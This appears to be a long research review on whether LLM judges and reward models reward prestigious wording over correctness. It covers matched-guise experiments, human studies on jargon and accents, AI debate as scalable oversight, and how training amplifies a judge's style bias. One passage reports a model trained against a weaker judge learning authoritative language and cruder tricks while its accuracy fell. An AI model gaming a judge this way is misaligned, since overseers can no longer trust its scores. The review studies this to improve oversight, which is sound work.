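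Tone had a large effect in other tests from the same study, where both answers were correct but one was clearer. When the clearer answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. The rate for the 2026 LLM judges fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. Because both answers were correct, these results don't show judges preferring a wrong answer to a right one. The emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the change.

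All five of the 2026 LLM judges tended to mark down a good answer when GPT-4-Turbo padded it with redundant phrases, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a judge, tended to favour padded answers. Padding a wrong answer with repetition might therefore make current judges less likely to favour it. Jev also marked down padding in good answers, but elaborate wrong answers still misled it on RM-Bench, perhaps because extra detail looks more like substance than repetition does.

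Most cues were much more likely to reverse a verdict when the judge had been less confident in it. A cue reversed 30% of the verdicts to which a decision model had given a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. This is what the condition $b>c$ predicts, since a small bonus can only reverse a close decision. However, an emotional tone or a made-up citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

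### Has anyone tested register directly?

None of these studies systematically pairs right answers in less prestigious language with wrong answers in more prestigious language. Two experiments from earlier sections come close, but they test only particular features of prestigious language. Datta and Baitalik's judge almost never preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged right one, but it had a reference answer. Ji and colleagues' judges, which had no reference answers, on average scored good research ideas in plain language above weak ones in persuasive language only slightly more than half the time, with large differences between judges.

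In an example from Mire and colleagues, the right answer to 45 divided by 9 lost after it was translated into African American English. This shows that wording can outweigh correctness, but one garbled sentence can't show how often. It is probably rare on questions that a judge can check for itself, and more likely on questions that are too hard for it, where it has little except the wording to go on.

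## Why would a judge treat wording as evidence, and when is that a mistake?

If right answers tend to be more formal than wrong ones, a judge that can't check an answer will make fewer errors by favouring formal wording than by ignoring it. That advantage disappears when writers of wrong answers learn to sound formal too. A judge that already knows whether an answer is right gains nothing by considering the wording.

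### What wording is worth to a judge that can't check the answer

Suppose half of the answers a judge grades are right, and every answer is worded either formally or plainly. Three quarters of the right answers are formal, but only a quarter of the wrong ones are. Formal wording is then three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and plain wording is three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

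The judge also checks the content of an answer, and the result supports it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds that the answer is right} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{check} \times \text{wording}.$$

The prior odds are 1, because right and wrong answers are equally common. The wording factor is 3 for a formal answer and 1/3 for a plain one. The check factor is how many times more likely a right answer is to pass the check than a wrong one. It might be 2 for a judge that can barely follow the argument, and 100 for a judge that can run a program and test its output.

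| Check factor | Formal answer is right | Plain answer is right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| 10 | 97% | 77% | 20 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97% | 3 |

Wording matters most when the judge can't reliably verify the answer. With the weak check, the judge should conclude that the plainly worded answer is probably wrong, even though the check supported it.

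On a logarithmic scale, formal wording adds log 3, or about 1.1 points, and plain wording subtracts the same amount. The 2.2-point difference is the same in every row of the table, so it works like a fixed bonus for prestige wording in the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model with such a bonus might be using the evidence correctly, if the bonus is the right size.

If the weak check is right two times out of three, using wording as well raises the judge's accuracy from 67% to 75%. But wording outweighs the check whenever the two conflict, so the judge accepts every formal answer and rejects every plain one, including the quarter of right answers that are plainly worded.

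The calculation also assumes that the check and the wording are independent evidence, but they often won't be. If formal wording already raises a judge's assessment of an argument during the check, adding a bonus for formality counts the wording twice.

The factor of 3 is made up, and real factors may be much smaller. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference data, answers with jargon beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time. If the preferred answer were always the correct one, a cue of that strength would put the two answers in the weak-check row at about 69% and 65%.

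### Complex writing no longer means better research

Wording can be evidence of quality because good writing takes skill and effort, and people who put both into their writing may also do better work. Language models break this connection by letting people produce polished text with little of either. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in three large archives of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review.

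To identify papers written with AI help, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three archives and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Promotional language showed the same pattern.

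The AI-assisted papers were also more complex on average, so a judge that had learned the old pattern would tend to overrate them. Researchers who started using language models posted about 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, which makes the old pattern even less useful.

However, publication decisions and review scores come from people who have read the wording. Reviewers may like complex prose when a person wrote it and dislike prose that sounds like ChatGPT. Either taste would help produce the reversal even if wording were unrelated to the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues also say that they can't establish causes, since researchers choose whether to use AI, and their detector probably misses heavily edited text.

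The finding still matters for AI judges, because most of the answers they grade come from language models. If formal wording became equally common among right and wrong answers, the accuracy of the judge with the weak check would fall from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. The judge would then do better to ignore wording and rely on its check. If formal wording became three times as common among wrong answers, its accuracy would fall to 25%.

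People who stop treating wording as evidence could also turn to a worse cue. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may rely more on an author's reputation and institution.

### Meaningless equations and needlessly long words

How people respond to impressive language depends partly on whether they can see through it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, had an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its equation made no sense in either abstract.

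The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 people with degrees in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This fits the odds calculation. Readers may reasonably take an equation as a sign of careful work when they can't check it, but they don't need that sign when they can. But Eriksson didn't test anyone's mathematical ability, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The mathematically trained readers weren't ideal judges either, since they barely marked the abstract down for containing a nonsensical sentence.

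Long words lowered applicants' ratings in Oppenheimer (2006), *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford undergraduates read extracts from application essays for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Their decision and their confidence in it were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The original extracts averaged 0.67. When Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus, the average fell to −2.1.

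Automatically substituting longer words could easily produce bad prose, so he also took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced them with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, readers of a passage by Descartes rated its author as more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations.

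The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports p-values below 0.05 for the application essays and the Descartes translations, but its test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The result for the dissertation abstract is almost exactly at the 0.05 threshold.

Oppenheimer attributes the lower ratings to processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read. A hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence. But in a test with only 27 students, ratings went up when the text was faint because the printer was low on toner. He suggests that readers noticed the cause and overcorrected for it.

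The students in Oppenheimer's experiments marked down long words, even though long words can be evidence of ability. He cites a study in which students who used more of them in class assignments also got higher exam grades. The students in his experiments may have realised that these particular words were unnecessary. Many would have known the trick, since 86.4% of the 110 Stanford undergraduates in a separate poll admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

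He also doubts that experts would react the same way. They find their own field's jargon easier to read, and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider.

### Does an accent make a statement less believable?

Accent experiments come closer to isolating a guise effect because the words stay the same. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", to native English speakers, who marked how true each one seemed on a 14-centimetre line. Statements in a native accent averaged 7.59 cm, compared with 6.95 for a mild foreign accent and 6.84 for a heavy one.

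The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out the experimenter's statements, so what the speakers themselves knew was irrelevant. Lev-Ari and Keysar therefore attribute the result to processing fluency, the ease with which a statement is understood, rather than to prejudice. They suggest that people learn to associate ease with truth because true statements are repeated more often, and repetition makes a statement easier to process. They also cite experiments in which people who experienced the opposite pattern began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. If so, people use fluency as evidence, much as the judge in the odds calculation uses formality.

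In a second experiment, the researchers told listeners that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable. The penalty for mild accents disappeared, but heavily accented statements still scored about 0.6 lower than those from native speakers.

Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect:

- Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, used almost the same method with 65 listeners and found no difference. Background noise, which made statements harder to understand, didn't make them less believable either.
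- Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, played statements by 20 native and 20 foreign speakers of Italian to 60 listeners. On a six-point scale, new statements averaged 3.58 in a native accent and 3.50 in a foreign one, which was not a significant difference.
- Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated a 2021 follow-up by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari. In the original, listeners who had not just been exposed to Polish accents rated British-accented statements at about 60 out of 100 and Polish-accented ones at 38. In the replication, with 216 listeners, every average was between 53 and 55.

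These failures don't completely rule out the fluency explanation. The listeners in the Italian study didn't find the foreign speakers significantly harder to understand, and those in the Polish replication understood the accent well even without practice. An accent might still make listeners believe a speaker less when they struggle to understand it. But the noise experiments are evidence against this too, and the original effect was only about 5% of the scale.

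Prestige may have a separate effect. In *From accent to content* (2025), 158 listeners from Madrid and the Canary Islands rated the credibility of invented news items from 0 to 5. Items in the more prestigious Madrid accent averaged 3.12, and those in the Canarian accent averaged 3.04. Listeners from both places showed the same tendency, so they weren't just favoring their own accent. But the difference was barely significant, and each accent had only two speakers, so it could come from their individual voices.

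A lower opinion of a speaker doesn't always make people believe the speaker less. In the Italian study, a separate group rated the foreign speakers as less competent, yet this had no detectable effect on how true their statements seemed. Kuyucu (2025), in *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak*, found that listeners rated speakers with non-standard accents as less competent but more truthful, apparently because the speakers seemed warmer.

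Written research is a closer match for what AI judges grade. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) had scholars rate the scientific quality of abstracts. Each abstract had two versions with the same scientific content, but only one followed the conventions of international academic English. They found preliminary evidence that scholars rate the other version lower.

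Their experiment came out of a dispute about whether such bias exists. The linguist Ken Hyland had argued that the evidence for linguistic injustice in publishing was weak and that the idea distracted from bigger problems, such as unequal access to research resources. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues had replied that a lack of evidence for bias doesn't show there is none.

Taken together, the human experiments suggest that people are impressed by what they can't evaluate and put off by what they find needlessly difficult, rather than generally preferring prestigious language. A reward model trained on people's choices could learn either reaction, depending on who the raters were and what they could check.

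### When is a guise effect an error?

Some guise effects are reasonable. Clarity is a merit, so if one version of an answer is easier to follow, a judge of overall quality should give it a higher score. Technical vocabulary can also be more precise, and Oppenheimer makes the same exception for a long word when it is the best word.

A user may also need standard or formal wording. Someone who asks for a letter to a court probably wants formal English, even if the request is in African American English. But if a judge scores standard English higher only because its training data contained little African American English, the score is not evidence of what the user wants.

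The harder case is a task that asks only whether an answer is correct. One view is that the judge should use any evidence that makes its verdicts more accurate, including wording. The opposing view is that it should grade each answer on its content, regardless of how often similarly worded answers are right. In the odds calculation, the judge that used wording was more accurate overall but rejected every right answer in plain language. In an exam, that would be hard to defend to the students whose right answers were rejected.

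On both views, wording isn't evidence of correctness when a judge sees two versions of an answer side by side and can tell that they make the same claim, because the versions must then be equally correct. A judge that sees only one version can't make this comparison. Favoring certain wording can therefore be an error in pairwise scoring but a reasonable guess in absolute scoring.

Hedging is a partial exception, because removing a hedge can change the claim. In a matched-guise experiment on hedging, a difference in scores is evidence of an error only if both versions commit the writer to the same thing.

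To decide whether a guise effect is an error, it helps to settle what the score is supposed to measure before looking at the results. The American Society for Microbiology, in *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* (2025), gives peer reviewers similar advice, telling them to set their criteria in advance and not change them partway through. The answer then depends on what the judge knows:

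| Situation | Is a higher score for the formal version an error? |
|---|---|
| Clarity or suitability counts | Only if the gap is larger than the intended readers would give |
| Only correctness counts, and the judge can tell that both versions make the same claim | Yes |
| Only correctness counts, and the judge has a reference answer that settles the question | Yes |
| Only correctness counts, and the judge sees one version that it can't fully check | Only if the gap is larger than the evidence from wording justifies |

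Researchers can test whether a judge gives wording too much weight by comparing its confidence in formal and plain answers with how often those answers are right. Suppose a judge gives 100 formal answers and 100 plain ones an 80% chance of being right. If about 80 in each group are right, the judge is giving wording the weight it deserves. If only 70 of the formal answers but 90 of the plain ones are right, it is giving formal wording too much weight. Researchers need to use the kind of answers the judge will grade, and repeat the test whenever a new model starts writing them.

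## Does debate between AI systems correct for wording or reward it?

Debate can help a judge reject wrong answers, but the existing experiments don't show whether it also makes the judge less sensitive to wording. They compare stronger advocates with weaker ones, or debate with consultancy, and in each comparison the arguments change along with the wording. A direct test would swap the debaters' writing styles, keep their arguments the same, and count how many verdicts change.

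### Two predictions

The case for debate rests on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) set out to test this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. If the assumption is true, debate should correct for wording. Suppose one system argues that "the buoyancy of ice is unquestionably attributable to the air that it entrains during solidification." A judge that can't check this may accept it. In a debate, the opponent can reply that clear ice with no air bubbles floats too, which gives the judge a simple fact to weigh against the impressive sentence. In the earlier formula, the reply raises $c$, the points that the judge adds for correctness, so the same wording bonus $b$ is less likely to decide the verdict.

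Debate could also cancel the advantage of polished wording. Researchers often use two copies of the same model as debaters, and the copies tend to write in the same style, so the judge usually reads two equally polished arguments. A consultant, by contrast, writes the only polished text the judge sees.

Debate might instead reward wording, because the judge has to choose between two texts. Even a slight preference can decide that choice, as when GPT-4o-mini nearly always picked the assertive one of two correct answers. A judge who can't follow a sound but technical objection may still side with the debater who sounds better. Even if the debaters are copies of the same model, one may write better than the other, since arguing for something false could change how a model writes.

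### Four advocates and fifteen hard cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. These cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether an AI judge was persuaded of something false.

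GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, the researchers drew one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and asked a model to decide the case as a court would. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if a judge's decisions didn't depend on the advocate, each advocate would win about half the time. Suppose two advocates meet in $n$ trials and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them. The judge's persuadability for that pair is

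$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, $p_2$ is 50/200, or 0.25. $p_2$ is 0 when both win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate. The researchers calculated an overall figure for each judge by adding up $|m_1 - m_2|$ for all six pairs of advocates and dividing by twice the total number of trials.

The overall figures ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so stronger advocates won about 58% of the time before the least persuadable judge and 70% before the most persuadable one. When the advocates were most unequally matched, the stronger one won from 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 was generally the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

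A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of all, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in some of the trials, it changed its verdict 58% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they showed each judge a single argument against the decision it had reached on its own, GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82% of cases. It seems to have been easy to persuade but unable to tell which of two arguments was stronger, so its choices between them were close to random.

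This experiment tests how a judge chooses between two competing texts. The advocates never replied to each other, so neither could expose the other's mistakes.

### Legal content or rhetorical form?

GPT-5.1 may have beaten GPT-4o by finding better legal points or by wording the same points better. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations in two ways.

First, they gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If GPT-4o was losing because it missed good points, the summary should have helped. Persuadability did fall in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

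Suttle and Lillis then had two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against itself, with the summary given to only one side. Across four judges, the side with the summary won 56% to 68% of trials for GPT-4o and 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1. It won more often in all eight comparisons, which Suttle and Lillis calculate would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. That figure treats the eight results as independent, but the four judges were deciding the same cases on arguments from the same two advocates. Still, GPT-4o's gains were significant when the researchers combined the four judges' results, so content probably matters at least a little.

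The second test compared American and Irish cases. Language models probably know more American law than Irish law. Suttle and Lillis reason that if judges respond to the quality of legal arguments, they should be more persuadable on American cases, where they can better recognise a good argument. Persuadability was higher for American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, two for each judge set-up, but the difference was significant in only 13 of the 40.

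This result has other explanations. There were only five cases per country, and the American ones may have given a skilled advocate more to work with. The advocates also know more American law, which could widen the gap between a strong advocate and a weak one. The prediction could even go the other way, as Suttle and Lillis mention, since a judge that knows the law well has less need to rely on the advocates.

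Neither test keeps the legal points fixed while changing the wording. Together they suggest that content has some effect, but they can't show how much of GPT-5.1's advantage came from its prose. The judges also favored different kinds of argument. The advocate that made more separate points won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but only 43% before Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget.

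### Do legal experts prefer the same advocates?

If the AI judges were responding to good legal argument, legal experts should prefer the same advocates. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and choose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge.

The two graduates made the same choice for 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, barely more than the 50% or so expected from guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, though the result was significant for only one graduate. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest. One put Gemini 3 Pro last, and the other put Claude Sonnet 4.5 last.

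The AI judges may therefore have marked GPT-4o down for something that the graduates didn't care about, such as its style. But the two graduates chose GPT-4o in 44% and 49% of its comparisons, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%. Because there were only two graduates and they disagreed so much, the study can't show what experts as a group would prefer. Experienced judges might also choose differently from recent graduates.

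### When a critic helps

Earlier results on persuasion were more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate, and so did making the debaters more persuasive. If persuasiveness had mostly been style, it should have helped the wrong side about as much as the right one. But the debaters could tell the judge what was in the passage, and the debater with the right answer had better evidence to report.

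*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate when the judge can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer.

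The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
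|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate produced significant gains for the first three judges but not for the other two. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matches the optimistic prediction, since a consultant's advocacy tended to make judges approve too many solutions.

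Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and that the judge must check what the critic says. The judges in the last two rows often just summarised the critic's opinion. Wording could affect such judges more, because they have little to go on except how convincing the critic sounds, but this is an inference, since the researchers didn't vary the wording. They also can't tell which condition matters more, because in each of the five pairings both conditions either held or failed.

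The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. A critic can therefore expose an error without a long exchange, at least when the error is a failed test case or a wrong square in a grid. The critic was also free to agree with a correct solution. A well-worded attack could do more harm in debates with assigned sides, where one debater has to attack the right answer.

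### Human judges improved, but most AI judges didn't

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each arguing for its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after each debate, people and AI models chose which statement they believed.

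Among human judges who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain. Among those in consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could be chance, since one group had roughly 90 people and the other 80.

Most AI judges didn't improve with debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly after consultancy. The strongest models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had little room to raise their accuracy.

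The researchers also prompted some AI judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Debate slightly strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false one. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

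Prestigious wording is unlikely to explain many of these errors, because the same model wrote both sides under the same word limit. The judges' existing beliefs seem to have mattered more. But with the same model on both sides, the experiment can't show what happens when one debater sounds more authoritative than the other.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of two AI judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, varied less with debate than with a single consultant. The judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant arguing for the right answer raised their accuracy, and one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it sharply. In debates, GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

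### Persuasive arguments and well-written ones

The better-written argument doesn't always win a debate. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and political questions several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its position when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, sometimes arguing for their own position and sometimes against it. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own position.

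GPT-5-chat then compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own position, without knowing which side the model held. It rated the arguments against that position as clearer and more relevant. If the debate judge had simply rewarded the clearer text, the models should have won more often when they argued against their own positions.

The judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs, which would weaken this apparent evidence for debate. When both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the models mostly agree on moral questions, a debater that defends its own belief is usually defending the judge's belief too. The questions also have no agreed right answers, so the result can't show that true arguments beat false ones. Different models judged the debates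 and rated the arguments, and their preferences may have differed.

The finding still gives a reason to doubt that the effects of wording cancel out when two copies of a model debate. If a model writes more clearly when it argues against its beliefs, and its beliefs are usually right, the copy defending the wrong answer will tend to write more clearly. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts could also learn to exploit the judge's preferences.

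Sometimes the judges debate before giving a verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had copies of one model discuss two answers in roles such as critic and scientist, and measured how often the verdict was inconsistent when the answers swapped places. For Qwen3-4B, discussion raised this rate from 13% to 33% on easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. The larger Qwen3-30B became less consistent on easy comparisons but more consistent on hard ones.

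In one discussion, the first speaker wrongly said there was no evidence linking the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two agreed, and the group rejected the better answer. Feng and colleagues blame the first speaker's "dominant and professional tone". The other speakers may instead have followed the first opinion given, or made the same mistake themselves, since all three were the same model. The researchers didn't repeat the discussion with the same error in plainer language.

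### Swapping the debaters' wording

The missing experiment would use debates on questions with known answers. Researchers would rewrite each debate twice. In one version, the debater with the right answer uses prestige wording and the other uses plain wording. In the second, they swap styles. Each debater's points, evidence and order stay the same in both versions.

The judge gives a verdict on each version without seeing the other. Every debate then falls into one of four groups, shown here with invented numbers for 100 debates:

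| Winner when the right side has prestige wording | Winner when the wrong side has prestige wording | Debates | What decided the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side | Right side | 62 | The arguments or the judge's knowledge |
| Right side | Wrong side | 20 | Prestige wording |
| Wrong side | Right side | 4 | Plain wording |
| Wrong side | Wrong side | 14 | A misleading argument or a false belief |

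This judge is right 82% of the time when the right side has the prestige wording and 66% of the time when the wrong side has it. Truth gives the right side an advantage in both versions, while wording helps it in one and hurts it in the other. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the right side's lead is $c+b$ in the first version and $c-b$ in the second:

$$c+b = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5, \qquad c-b = \log\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 0.7.$$

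So $c$ is about 1.1 and $b$ about 0.4. On average, truth counts for more than twice as much as wording with this judge, but swapping the wording still changes 24 verdicts out of 100.

Some of those changes would be random, because a model can give different verdicts on the same text. Having the model judge each version twice would show how many. Random changes should favour each style about equally, so the difference between 20 and 4 is better evidence of a preference than the total of 24.

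Researchers would test whether debate corrects for wording by comparing these results with the judge's verdicts on the opening statements alone. If rebuttals expose well-worded errors, $c$ should be higher after the full debate. If they make the judge less impressed by style, $b$ should be lower, but if they mainly give the better-sounding debater more chances to impress, $b$ should be higher.

Speaker order needs the same care as wording, since reversing the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases. Khan and colleagues could reverse the order in their automated debates without running them again, because they wrote the prompts so that debaters never referred to themselves or each other as A or B. In a register swap, researchers would also have to rewrite any passage in which one debater quotes the other. Hedges and boosters are best tested separately,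 because changing them can change the claim.

A brief search of arXiv, where most of this research appears, found no experiment with exactly this design, though one may exist. The closest match was *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which stages courtroom debates in which a speaker must use a particular persuasive technique. One technique is jargon, with the instruction that it "should do persuasive work rather than merely naming the facts". For example, a speaker might say that a witness "presents a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure" instead of saying that the witness got one time wrong but is otherwise reliable.

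That example could be used as is in a register swap, because the plain and technical versions make much the same claim. But a speaker told to use jargon can also choose different arguments. Another technique in the study, making the speech longer, requires the speaker to add a supporting reason and the facts behind it, which a judge could reasonably credit. For a register swap, researchers would need to change only the wording of the finished speeches.

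## What happens when a model is trained on such a judge's scores?

Training can turn a judge's slight preference for formal wording into a strong habit in the model. Accuracy suffers mainly when the judge can't check the answer and so gives little credit for being right. In one large experiment, a model trained against a weaker judge learned to use authoritative language, along with cruder tricks, while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented most of the damage. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of wording, so the estimates below of how fast a wording habit grows are theoretical.

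### From a small bonus to a strong habit

Developers usually want a model to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model they started with. A common way to do this is to maximise the average score minus a penalty:

$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the judge's score for response $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give it. Both averages are over the trained model's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

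At the maximum, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response. Otherwise, the model could do better by moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now take two guises of the same answer, and suppose the judge gives the formal one $b$ extra points. Dividing one probability by the other gives

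$$\frac{\pi(\text{formal})}{\pi(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{formal})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})} \times e^{b/\beta}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the formal wording by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that used both wordings equally often before training would choose the formal one 88% of the time afterward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same 0.2 points would make a judge pick the formal wording only 55% of the time, a preference that is easy to miss when testing the judge.

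The result also depends on how often the starting model writes formally. This table shows the share of formal answers after training, with $\beta=0.1$:

| Formal share before training | $b=0.1$ | $b=0.2$ | $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the 0.18-point bonus for jargon that a reward model could learn from Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference data would multiply the odds of jargon by about 6. (The reward models they tested didn't actually prefer jargon.)

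These results are derived rather than measured. They assume that training reaches the best possible policy and that the bonus never changes. Real training runs often stop earlier, and some rescale the scores or use no penalty, so the odds in a real model are unlikely to rise by exactly 7.4.

### When does accuracy suffer?

Training a model with a bonus for formal wording doesn't necessarily make it less accurate, because an answer can be both correct and formal. If a judge gives $c$ points for correctness and $b$ points for formal wording, and has to choose between a wrong formal answer and a correct plain one, it picks the wrong answer when $b$ is greater than $c$. But during training, the model can also write a correct formal answer, which scores higher than either.

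Suppose that on some hard question, the starting model's answers are 10% right and formal, 40% right and plain, 30% wrong and formal, and 20% wrong and plain. Its accuracy is 50%. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives these accuracies after training:

| Points for correctness ($c$) | No bonus for formality | Bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the judge can't check) | 50% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 99% |

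In the middle row, accuracy rises even though $b$ is greater than $c$, but it rises less than it would without the bonus. Accuracy falls only in the top row, where the judge gives no credit for correct answers.

Even there, accuracy falls because the starting model's wrong answers were more often formal than its right ones. If formal wording had been equally common in both, accuracy would have stayed at 50%. A preference for confident phrasing seems more worrying than one for formality, because the right answer to an unsettled question may need a hedge, and the model can't remove the hedge without changing the claim.

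### Less variety

The model's answers also become more alike, even if their accuracy doesn't change. Suppose the starting model uses each of the five parts of a prestige register half the time, independently of the others, so one answer in 32 has all five. If the judge adds 0.2 points for each part, 53% of answers have all five after training.

In one experiment, reward models gave standard English replies higher scores even when the prompt was in African American English (AAE). A model trained on those scores would tend to answer AAE speakers in standard English, even those who would prefer AAE. The AAE replies in the experiment were machine-generated, so the real pressure toward standard English could be weaker.

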